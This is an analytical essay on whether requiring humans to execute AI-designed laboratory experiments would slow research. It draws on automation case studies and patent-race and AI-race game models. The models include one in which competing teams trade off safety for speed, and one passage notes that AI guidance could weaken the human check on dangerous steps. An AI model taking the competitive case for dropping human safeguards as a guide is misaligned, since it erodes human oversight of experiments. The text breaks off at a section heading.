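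Derek Lowe, a columnist on the drug industry, argues that chemistry rarely limits how quickly a drug reaches the market, and that all the chemistry before clinical trials can cost very little compared with the trials themselves. Suppose a company takes 4.5 years to find a drug candidate, the industry average in the blog essay on drug design, and trials and regulatory review take another seven. If robots halved the first period, the whole project would fall from 11.5 years to 9.25, so it would take 1.24 times as long under the rule as with robots. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise warn that experiments and trials may keep AI's overall effect on productivity small for a long time.

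Hands-on work therefore plausibly takes up most of the cycle in synthetic chemistry and in short molecular protocols with fast instruments, but not in work with slow-growing cells, lifespan studies or clinical trials. A company that cares mainly about approved drugs would gain much less from dropping the rule than one that sells molecules or laboratory data.

### The objection from people who run laboratories

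Many people with bench experience doubt that execution is what holds experiments up, even in hands-on fields. The manager of one academic biotechnology laboratory has a rule of thumb that success at the bench is 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. On this view, scientists rarely automate bench work because it seldom holds them up, while grant applications, detailed planning and unexpected failures take far more effort.

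Surveys of researchers' hours give some support. Chemistry World reports that the average researcher in *Nature*'s 2016 jobs survey spent only 38% of their time on research, although those under 35 spent more than half. In an older survey of 347 readers for The Scientist's *A Week in a Scientist's Life*, experiments, writing and reading together took a little over half of a 52-hour week. Compared with five years earlier, 55% of the readers spent less time doing experiments and 37% spent more time planning them. MyAmici's *Why Scientists Lose 20% of Their Research Time to Admin* puts purchasing and other administration at up to a fifth of research time, but MyAmici sells a service to solve this problem.

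These figures show how scientists spend their week, but the tasks that fill it may not be the ones that hold up an experiment. Another researcher who answered questions for I'm a Scientist worked at the bench for several days to start a culture of brain cells. While the cells grew, feeding them took only 20 minutes at a time, so the researcher wrote and planned the next experiments. That desk work took many hours without delaying anything. Paperwork lengthens the cycle only when the next experiment has to wait for it, as with an order for a missing reagent or an application for ethics approval.

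AI has also made much of the paperwork faster. The laboratory manager set up an AI agent that drafts protocols and turns spoken notes into journal entries, and after two weeks estimated that they were getting two to three times as much done per week. This is one person's impression of a new tool, but it shows that execution will take up a growing share of the time. If we read the 80–15–5 rule as shares of time, making preparation and documentation ten times faster raises execution from 5% to 34% of the total. Making them a hundred times faster raises it to 84%. The practitioners' objection was a good reason not to buy robots before AI agents arrived, but it gets weaker as the agents improve.

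Better records can even make some experiments unnecessary. In a survey by the laboratory software company Sapio Sciences, described in R&D World, 65% of scientists said they had repeated an experiment because the earlier results were too hard to find or reuse. An AI that can search old notebooks would save scientists both the paperwork and the repeated bench work.

Physical troubleshooting is harder to speed up. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques expects people to stay significantly involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there. Until then, such delays affect automated laboratories too, and possibly last longer there because fewer people are present to notice the problem.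 These delays lengthen the cycle with or without the rule, so the rule adds proportionally less time to it.

### Hiring more people

Where manual work does delay experiments, the simplest remedy is to assign more people to it. For the tumour libraries, three technicians can apparently match the robot's speed, at a modest extra cost. Preparing 96 libraries by hand takes 17 more hours of work than with the robot. At an assumed $50 an hour, including overheads, that comes to $850, or about $9 per library.

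Automation can save on consumables as well as labour. In *Improved efficiency of two-step amplicon PCR using an acoustic liquid handler*, it cut the work of preparing a 96-well plate from 12.4 person-hours to 6.5, saving about $300 at the same wage. It also cut the cost of consumables from about $2,200 to $1,500, partly by halving the cost of the two main reactions. Hiring more technicians could supply the labour that automation saves, but it would not reduce spending on consumables.

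Extra people raise throughput, and they shorten cycles where a team can divide the samples. When a single sample must go through a long chain of steps, shortening the cycle requires a night shift instead. A bench with one full-time worker is idle for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. If a molecule takes six steps of eight hours' work each, one chemist finishes in six working days, or eight days counting the weekend. Chemists working in shifts around the clock could finish in two days. Covering every hour takes slightly more than four full-time people per bench, and mistakes can happen at each handover.

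Hiring can overcome the limits of hands-on work more easily in one laboratory than across a whole country. The United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers, by McCarty's figure, and a tenfold increase in bench work would need far more trained people than anyone could recruit quickly. A newcomer can learn one routine protocol fairly fast, but learning to recognize why it failed takes much longer.

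Scientists themselves may be the quickest source of skilled labour. If the average researcher spends 38% of the week on research and AI takes over most of the rest, research hours could roughly double without new hires. Not all of the added hours would be spent on bench work, and senior scientists may be out of practice or unwilling, but they already have much of the training a new technician would need.

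Drug companies also buy synthesis and testing from contract firms, often in countries with lower wages. This adds capacity quickly but can slow the cycle. *Query Matters* notes that large companies usually get test results from their own laboratories within a week, while outside testing can take much longer. Outsourcing also complicates the rule, since a customer who sends a design abroad may not know whether a person or a robot did the work.

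### AI that guides the person at the bench

Instead of adding people, a laboratory could use AI to make each of them more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects a period in which AI directs human manual workers before robots replace them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise each of them in real time, improve the overall process and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise the world's physical output about tenfold:

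| Source of the gain | Increase | How Forethought estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose desk jobs AI has taken over switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The estimate covers all manual work, and laboratory work may differ. The first two factors probably overlap, since top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers. Top firms may also own better machines, which workers elsewhere would not get from advice through an earpiece.

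Of the three factors, only the first speeds up the hands-on work itself. More workers mainly raise throughput. Better organisation cuts queueing, and the compounds that waited days for 11 minutes of work suggest that this gain could be large. In the 20-day example, if hands-on work were twice as fast, the human-execution rule would slow the cycle by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.15. If better organisation made the same work another three times faster, the factor would fall to about 1.1, and robots would have almost no advantage in cycle time.

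Evidence from the bench is less encouraging. The randomized study of novices that Chan and colleagues reviewed found no significant benefit from mid-2025 language models. Those models could not see the novices' hands, and newer systems are much more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what a 2026 model with a camera could do. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that good written advice is enough. Trained technicians have less to learn than novices, so AI might help them mostly by catching slips, such as a skipped well or the wrong tube, which can waste a whole cycle if they aren't caught early.

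OpenAI's cloning project suggests a more promising way for AI to help. GPT-5 improved the protocol while the scientists worked at their normal speed. An AI could likewise reduce hands-on time by finding a protocol with fewer steps.

However, close guidance may weaken the reason for having people in the lab. A technician who follows each instruction as it comes through an earpiece has less time to wonder what the experiment is for, and may be less likely to refuse a dangerous step.

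### Choosing experiments that teach more

A laboratory can also finish sooner by running fewer experiments. In mathematics, an AI can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because checking them takes almost no effort. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The choice of test therefore matters much more in biomedicine.

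Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, measures this value in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possible designs. The time a project takes is then roughly

total time = (bits needed / bits gained per cycle) × cycle time

Beal's example is a bacterium with five added enzymes. For each enzyme, the designer chooses among ten versions of each of two DNA sequences that control how much of it the cell makes. The five genes can also go in any order and face either way, which gives 38 trillion designs, or about 45 bits. Testing 10 billion designs at random would gain only 0.0004 bits. Adding stretches of DNA called insulators makes the order and direction of the genes irrelevant. This cuts the number of designs by a factor of 3,840, a gain of 11.9 bits. By comparison, Beal estimates that a robotic system can prepare about 10,000 samples per cycle and a person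 working by hand about 100.

Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley reach a similar conclusion about drug screening in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They focus on predictive validity, the correlation between how well candidates do in a laboratory test and how well they would do in patients. Raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can do more to improve the odds that a chosen candidate works than screening ten or even a hundred times as many.

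A simple model shows why. Suppose test scores and true merit both follow bell curves, and the laboratory picks the candidate with the highest score. That candidate's expected merit is its score multiplied by the correlation between scores and merit, with both measured in standard deviations above average. Screening 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000 raises the expected top score from 3.85 to 4.38, which increases expected merit by 14%. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 20%. Extra screening mostly finds candidates with higher scores rather than greater merit. But a more valid test may take years to develop, because researchers have to compare its predictions with what happens in patients.

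Drug companies already report large reductions in the number of molecules they make. According to the blog essay on drug design, the AI drug company Exscientia has found candidates after synthesizing 150 to 250 compounds, compared with the usual 500 to 1,200. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* describes a drug, INS018_055, that reached mid-stage trials after chemists made fewer than 80 compounds, 92% to 98% fewer than in traditional campaigns. The paper warns that such reductions are case-specific. Successful programmes also get more publicity than failed ones, so the typical reduction is probably smaller.

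In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses how much better choices could achieve. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much extra intelligence adds to progress when other things, such as the speed of experiments, limit it. In a passage that McCarty quotes, he accepts that growing cells can take days or weeks "with no obvious way to speed it up", but he still predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Part of his reason is that a few broadly useful tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of that progress, and a more intelligent researcher might find such tools sooner. He also imagines an AI that gets its experiments done either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, so his forecast does not require replacing people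 in the lab.

McCarty is more doubtful about the near term, because biologists still cannot reliably predict even whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli*, and an AI needs experimental data to do better. The model in Agrawal and colleagues' chapter gives more reason for optimism. It multiplies the productivity of four stages (generating questions, ideas and candidate designs, then testing), so a question twice as good doubles the output even if testing gets no faster, though a laboratory with robots can benefit from the better question too.

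When a search runs one cycle at a time, better choices of experiment don't change how many times faster robots are than people. If a cycle takes ten days with people and five with robots, a project of 15 cycles takes 150 days or 75. If a better AI needs only five cycles, the project takes 50 days or 25. The robots are still twice as fast, but they save 25 days instead of 75. Better choices do more to close the gap in throughput. If a programme needs 80 compounds instead of 1,000, a small team of chemists may be able to make them all, and a robot's capacity to make the other 920 would no longer be useful.

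## How much time automated laboratories save

The third premise of the argument is that machines can take over the hands-on work, doing it about as well as people and at a price competitors will pay. Automated laboratories can already run thousands of experiments a week. It is harder to say how much sooner they produce an answer, because many published speedups measure something other than the speed of the physical work.

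### From single machines to a laboratory

Most laboratory machines do one job. A liquid handler measures out fluids, an incubator keeps samples warm, and a plate reader measures how brightly each sample glows. In an ordinary laboratory, people carry samples between the machines and start each machine. In an automated laboratory, robot arms and tracks move the samples, and software starts the machines.

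Ginkgo Bioworks builds its laboratory in Boston from carts. Each cart holds one instrument and a robot arm, which moves plates of samples between the instrument and a track that connects the carts. Scheduling software decides which plate goes where and when, so that many experiments can share the same machines. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe what happened when OpenAI connected GPT-5 to this system. A plate there has 384 wells, each holding one tiny reaction, and it went through these steps:

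| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Propose 78 mixtures, each repeated in four wells | GPT-5 |
| Check that the ingredients exist and the volumes fit | Validation software |
| Put the same base liquid in every well | Bulk dispenser |
| Add the ingredients that differ between mixtures | Dispenser that moves droplets with sound |
| Add DNA | Liquid handler |
| Add cell extract and shake for 30 seconds | Bulk dispenser |
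| Hold at 30°C, usually for 20 hours | Incubator |
| Dilute and measure the glow | Bulk dispenser and plate reader |
| Prepare, load and unload reagents and plastic plates | People |

The results went back to GPT-5 as a data file. Ginkgo's staff had written the robots' instructions beforehand, and GPT-5 only filled in the recipes. Some designs failed the software check, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Only two flawed plates out of 480 got through. One had too much liquid in its wells, and the other contained only glucose and ribose because GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly.

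### GPT-5 at Ginkgo

GPT-5 was used to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Over six rounds in six months, it found a recipe that produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. The new recipe also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

The $422 figure comes from tests that scientists did by hand. The robots screened recipes in plates, and scientists then retested the best ones in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The $422 recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, slightly more than the earlier recipe's yield of about 0.25 in plates. Another recipe, at $430 per gram, yielded 0.72 in plates. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's published results, so the two figures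 do not come from a side-by-side test.

The team made some of the improvements itself. Before the fourth round, it gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the preprint describing the $698 recipe. It also switched to a different DNA design and a better cell extract. Performance jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures tested | What people changed |
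|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated ingredients that the machines dispensed badly |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Afterwards, began buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Afterwards, improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 more tools and data, and retested the best recipes by hand |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning to select designs |

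The reported totals differ. Smith and colleagues give 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in their results, but 36,000 on more than 580 plates in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also has the larger figures. Neither document explains the difference. The six rounds in the table add up to a third total, 28,008 mixtures. The larger figure may include repeats, since 480 full plates of 78 would hold 37,440 mixtures, but that would not explain the extra 100 plates. Depending on the total used, the laboratory averaged about 1,100 to 1,400 mixtures a week.

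### Why a one-day incubation took a month

Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, but the project took about 180 days. The first three rounds took roughly four months and the last three took two months, so even the later rounds averaged about 20 days each.

This is partly because the rounds were large. GPT-5 waited for dozens of plates before designing the next batch, and each plate needed its own plate of ingredients for the dispenser to draw from. The plates also shared the machines with other work, so at busy times some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours until a machine was free.

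The work people did during and between the rounds probably mattered more. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%. Scientists diluted some ingredients, replaced others that were forming solid particles, and tested the new versions by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra ingredients, and someone had to find out which could be bought and order them. Each new batch of cell extract meant growing bacteria overnight, fermenting them, washing and freezing the cells, breaking them open and spinning out the debris. An outside company produced the DNA. The rounds got faster once most of these problems were solved, which suggests that much of the first four months was spent getting the chemistry to work on the machines.

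In OpenAI's earlier cloning project, people carried out eight to ten reactions per round, and each round took one or two days. At Ginkgo, robots tested mixtures at about 35 to 45 times that rate, but each round took weeks. The experiments were too different for a direct comparison of robots and people.

One or two people could in theory have matched the average pace at Ginkgo. If a technician prepared each mixture once, with ten additions of ten seconds each, and then split it among four wells, the 28,000 to 36,000 mixtures would take 780 to 1,000 hours, or about five to six months of full-time work for one person, plus the time for splitting. In practice, the smallest volumes are hard to measure by hand, so people would need larger reactions and more reagents. Reagents already cost more than staff in such laboratories, according to Smith and colleagues. People doing this for months would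 also make mistakes, and each incorrectly filled well could mislead the AI.

OpenAI writes that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. That may be true while the machines are pipetting, but over the six-month project the laboratory averaged only 150 to 200 different mixtures a day. A rule requiring humans to carry out the experiments would therefore have slowed this project much less than the machines' top speed implies.

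### Crystals, connections and foam

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues at Google describe tests of an AI system called Co-Scientist with real laboratory equipment. In one test, the model Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote recipes for growing three semiconductors, each in a layer a few atoms thick, inside a reactor that deposits material from hot gas. All three grew at the first attempt.

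The AI cut the time to develop a recipe from days to minutes, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site that summarized The Decoder's coverage of the study. But people still loaded the samples, and the crystals from the fast recipes were smaller and less even than those from optimized recipes. Samuel Schmidgall, the lead researcher, did not know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

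Most of the time saved in this study came from faster design and from good recipes that avoided failed attempts. A laboratory that loads and runs its reactor by hand could have used the same recipes and saved nearly as much time. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the first premise, that AI has made design fast, than for the third.

Co-Scientist also designed a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material that chemists usually produce by etching with toxic chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the reactor produced a layered material with important similarities to the target. The team has not yet confirmed the atomic structure of the material it produced.

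Another obstacle has been that instruments from different manufacturers rarely share a communication standard. Anthropic says linking them usually takes weeks or months. Its Model Hardware Standard, which a first group of laboratories is testing, gives each device a small program that accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The program also gives the AI a file describing what the device can do and which safety limits apply, including facts that used to be in paper manuals or in a technician's memory. Anthropic says this cuts the time needed to link instruments to hours or minutes.

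Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to measure how samples respond to different doses of a substance. An AI agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras through three computers with incompatible interfaces. The experiments went about three times faster than before. This is one of the few figures on running experiments rather than designing them, but it compares the laboratory only with its own earlier practice. A threefold gain over badly connected machines is little evidence of how the system would compare with a well-organised team of technicians.

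At the drug company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude ran a standard test for protein concentration. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs until researchers pointed out the foam. Someone at the bench would probably have seen the foam immediately. An AI that keeps rewriting its code in response to a physical fault can lose more time than the robot saved, particularly if nobody is there until morning.

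### When execution outran checking

At the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes new inorganic materials, robots produce results faster than scientists can check them. The robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. Software compares each X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target material, then decides what to try next.

In 2023, the laboratory reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers doubted that the materials were new and that the data were enough to identify them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recounts that these critics questioned the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns and noted that it had overlooked disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal. A disordered version of a known material can look like a new one if the software is set up to give every element its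 own position. According to the corrected account, the laboratory made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days, and the results for four compounds were inconclusive.

The robots did carry out the syntheses, and 36 compounds in 17 days is still fast, but the original speed left out the time needed to establish what they had made. Suppose people would have taken 100 days to do the same syntheses, and proper checking takes an expert another 40 days in either case. The rule then makes the project 2.5 times as long (140 days against 57). If the checking were left out, the rule would appear to make the project almost 6 times as long.

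The laboratory now iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. If a sample must bake for three hours, a robot can finish a cycle 100 times sooner than a person only if the person needs at least 300 hours, or more than 12 days. A researcher who teaches, sleeps and waits for a free furnace might take that long, but a technician assigned to the job would not. The factor of 100 probably comes partly from doing work in parallel and from removing delays that better staffing could also remove.

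Speed may also have a benefit that such ratios don't measure. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that researchers who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get quick answers "tend to ask different questions".

### What an acceleration factor measures

Reviews of self-driving laboratories often report an "acceleration factor". It sounds like a measure of how fast the robots work, but it measures how few experiments the software needs. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define it as

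acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method / experiments needed by the AI-guided method

where both methods have to reach the same target, such as a certain strength or yield. The time each experiment takes does not enter the formula at all.

In the reviewed studies, the reference method needed 1.3 to 100 times as many experiments as the software, with a median of 6. This factor tended to be higher when the search involved more variables, such as temperature, pressure and the amounts of several ingredients. The reference method was usually random choice, which is a low standard because few scientists choose their experiments at random. In a simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10, a factor of about 1.3. In a harder search with ten variables, 50 expert chemists did better than the software over the first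 five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It also found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

The factor depends on the choice of target too. In one project that searched for tough 3D-printed structures, it is 18 if the target is the best structure from a grid of evenly spaced designs, and 56 if the target is the best structure the software found in a set time. Also, in most of the benchmarks, the software searches existing results instead of running new experiments.

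A laboratory that follows the human-execution rule still gets the full acceleration factor, because technicians can run whichever experiments the software picks. Suppose a random search needs 60 experiments and a software-guided search needs 10. If people complete one experiment a day and robots complete two, the random search takes people 60 days, while the guided search takes people 10 days and robots 5. The owner of the robots could truthfully advertise a twelvefold speedup, but dropping the rule would make the guided search only twice as fast.

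Some projects report the speedup from automation separately from other gains. Northwestern University's Trienens Institute reports that a search for a catalyst to make propylene, a raw material for plastics, took five rounds and was about 165 times faster than a conventional screening campaign. Laboratory automation contributed a factor of about 33, and researchers contributed a further factor of five by adjusting the model's priorities after every round. Only the factor of 33 is relevant to the human-execution rule, and screening is work that a laboratory can divide among more technicians.

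### The cost of setting up a run

A person can read a new protocol and start work. A robot needs someone to program the steps, arrange the equipment and test the result, and this cost is the same whether the protocol runs once or thousands of times. Suppose an automation engineer takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, and that an AI could reduce this to one hour of the engineer's time:

| Set-up time | Set-up cost | Per run, over 10,000 runs | Per run, over 50 runs |
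|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $0.40 | $80 |
| 1 hour | $100 | $0.01 | $2 |

If the robot saves half an hour of a technician's work per run, worth $25 at $50 an hour, a 40-hour set-up costing $4,000 pays for itself after 160 runs. If AI cuts the set-up to one hour, costing $100, it pays for itself after four. For a protocol that runs 10,000 times, the AI makes almost no difference, because the 40-hour set-up already cost only 40 cents per run. For one that runs 50 times, the AI turns a loss of $55 per run into a gain of $23.

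Set-up also takes time. In the 20-day example, a laboratory in which people execute the AI's designs takes 10.1 days per cycle, and one with robots takes 4.7. If the robots need new programming that delays the experiment by five working days, the advantage can disappear:

| Robot set-up | Cycle with robots | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 days | 2.15 |
| 1 hour, every cycle | 4.8 days | 2.1 |
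| 40 hours, once every ten cycles | 5.2 days on average | 1.9 |
| 40 hours, every cycle | 9.7 days | 1.04 |

This helps explain why companies first automated experiments that repeat the same steps. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion, which photographs cells after exposing them to different treatments, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. In exploratory research, scientists often change the protocol after every result, which puts this research in the last row of the table. If AI reduces set-up to an hour, such research moves up to the second row, and the rule begins to slow a large amount of work it would hardly have affected before.

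Anthropic's figure of hours or minutes covers connecting the instruments, which is only part of the set-up. *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to use laboratory instruments, cites a test in which AI agents could use the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of the 607 protocols the agents sent to be executable. GPT-5's much lower error rate at Ginkgo came from a narrower task, in which people had fixed the protocol and the model could change only the recipe. An AI that writes protocols in minutes saves less time if an engineer then has to check which ones will work.

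Robots can reuse what they have learned. *LabApprentice* mentions a system that needed 2 hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door for the first time and 3.5 minutes to open it again. It is not yet known whether the system's programs still help when the surroundings change. If they do, laboratories that share their programs could avoid most of the time needed to do a task for the first time.

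An automated laboratory must also be used enough to justify its purchase price. At the Innovative Genomics Institute, one engineer and one microbiologist run a $1-million automated system for studying microbes from cattle. If such a system lasted five years, its purchase price would come to $20 per run at 10,000 runs a year and $400 per run at 500. Faster programming lowers this figure only if it lets the laboratory do more runs. A company such as Ginkgo can spread the cost by selling time on its machines to many customers, but the customers may then have to wait for one another.

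### Where hands remain necessary in late 2026

Robots still depend on people for supplies. In the Ginkgo experiment, eight people loaded and unloaded materials or did the manual experiments, and six others monitored the laboratory remotely. Not all of these jobs were full-time, and one person can load enough reagent for thousands of reactions. Loading therefore takes far fewer hours than pipetting by hand would, but the laboratory stops if nobody restocks it.

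Repairs are less predictable. When a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab overnight, the system halts and alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem from home. Some faults need a person in the room. Older instruments may have no programming interface, so the Model Hardware Standard cannot control them. Ceder's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could press its start button.

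People are also still needed for lab work that scientists cannot fully explain. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points out that AI models have learned what is in papers and textbooks but lack the skill of getting a cell line to grow, which scientists learn through years of practice and failure. Better cameras and more recorded experiments may teach models some of this skill, but a robot that copies a scientist's movements will not necessarily detect when it should move differently.

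The third premise is already largely true for routine work with liquids in standard plates. It is much weaker for delicate cells, unfamiliar materials, improvised equipment and experiments that run only a few times. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares his laboratory with Waymo's driverless cars as they were five years ago, which implies that he expects the exceptions to become fewer.

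The people who remain in an automated laboratory are less of a safeguard than a rule requiring humans to carry out experiments would be. A technician who refills a bottle of buffer may not know which of a hundred experiments will use it, and a student who clears a jam at night is mainly trying to get the robots running again. Either could stop the laboratory, but neither sees enough of an experiment to know when to do so.

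## Why competitors would gain by dropping the rule

The time that robots save gives a laboratory a reason to drop the human-execution rule only if finishing sooner benefits the laboratory. The fourth premise is that the benefit is large, because rivals are pursuing the same results.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two equally capable firms are looking for the same drug. The first to find it gets a patent worth 100, and the other gets nothing. Each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. Both follow the rule at first, which makes their research cycles 2.15 times as long as they would be with robots, as in the 20-day example.

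If both firms keep the rule, each expects 50. If one firm drops it, its chance of winning rises to 2.15/3.15, so it expects about 68 and its rival about 32. If the rival then drops the rule too, each expects 50 again. A firm therefore gains about 18 by dropping the rule, whatever its rival does. It is better off keeping the rule only if dropping it would add more than about 18 to the accident costs the firm itself expects to bear.

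Writing c for the cost of the rule,

gain from dropping the rule = 100 × (c/(c + 1) − 1/2)

| Cost of the rule | Firm that drops it expects | Firm that keeps it expects | Gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (robots need a week of programming every cycle) | 51 | 49 | 1 |
| 1.2 (mostly waiting time) | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| 2.15 (the 20-day example) | 68 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 (mostly hands-on time) | 83 | 17 | 33 |

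Competitors have little temptation to drop the rule where robots save little time, so the fourth premise matters little in a field where the second or third is false.

The assumption that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed comes from economists' models of "memoryless" patent races. As Hill and Stein (2025) explain in *Race to the Bottom*, breakthroughs in these models arrive at random, and past spending does not improve the present odds, so a slower firm can win by luck. Luck matters less when the prize takes several breakthroughs. If each firm needed five, the faster one would win about 88% of the time, and the gain from dropping the rule would be 38 instead of 18.

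So far, two firms that both drop the rule end up no worse off than before. Accidents can change that. Suppose each firm that drops the rule causes expected losses of 15 to itself and 15 to its rival, perhaps because an accident at either would lead to a ban on the whole line of research. A firm's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the rule | 50 | 17 |
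| Firm drops the rule | 53 | 20 |

Each firm still does better by dropping the rule, but if both drop it, each gets 20 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, see their situation the same way. It argues that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second objection doesn't apply to the table, where the rival drops the rule anyway, but it matters if the rival's choice depends on what the first firm does.

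### Shared prizes and unequal rivals

In the example only the winner is rewarded, but in science the loser often gets something too. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 1,611 races in which separate teams had worked out the structure of the same protein or other large molecule. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of the two papers' total. If the firms in the example split the prize 56 to 44, a firm gains only about 2 by dropping the rule.

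The 822 structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey expected a harsher penalty. They predicted that the loser would get 59% fewer citations than the winner, which would make the gain about 8, and laboratories presumably act on what they believe. The 21% figure also comes from teams that had already finished when a rival published. A laboratory whose cycles take twice as long might still be far from finished, and editors of top journals rarely accept a paper submitted after a rival has published the result.

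Even a modest reward for being first seems to affect how people work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein compared protein structures of high and low scientific potential. Researchers finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but at about 0.7 standard deviations lower quality. The link between potential and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of the difference in quality. Giving up quality for speed is different from giving up a safeguard, but the temptation is similar.

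If one firm is already four times as fast as the other, it wins 80% of the time while both keep the rule. If only one firm dropped the rule, the faster firm would gain about 10 by doing so and the slower one about 15, so the slower firm has more reason to drop it first. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before learning to control its risks, finds that the laggard can hold back when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A weak competitor presumably sees little point in risking a disaster for a small chance of winning.

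### When the winner's disaster hits everyone

In the two-firm example, safety is all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which competitors can give up safety a little at a time. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

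Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

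s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

The other two cases in the paper give the teams more information. With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

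| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually raises the danger, and the one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

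Knowledge of rivals raises the danger in the two-team race because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while one with a large margin can be careful. Similarly, a laboratory far ahead of its competitors could keep the human-execution rule, but one with a close rival would be tempted to drop it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can therefore raise or lower the danger, since states that learn they are far apart compete less. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model even the smallest lead decides who wins.

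The model fits some laboratory work badly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model implies a disaster affects all competitors equally. An escaped pathogen might, but a fire or a contaminated batch would mostly hurt the firm responsible.

### Commitments and repeated dealings

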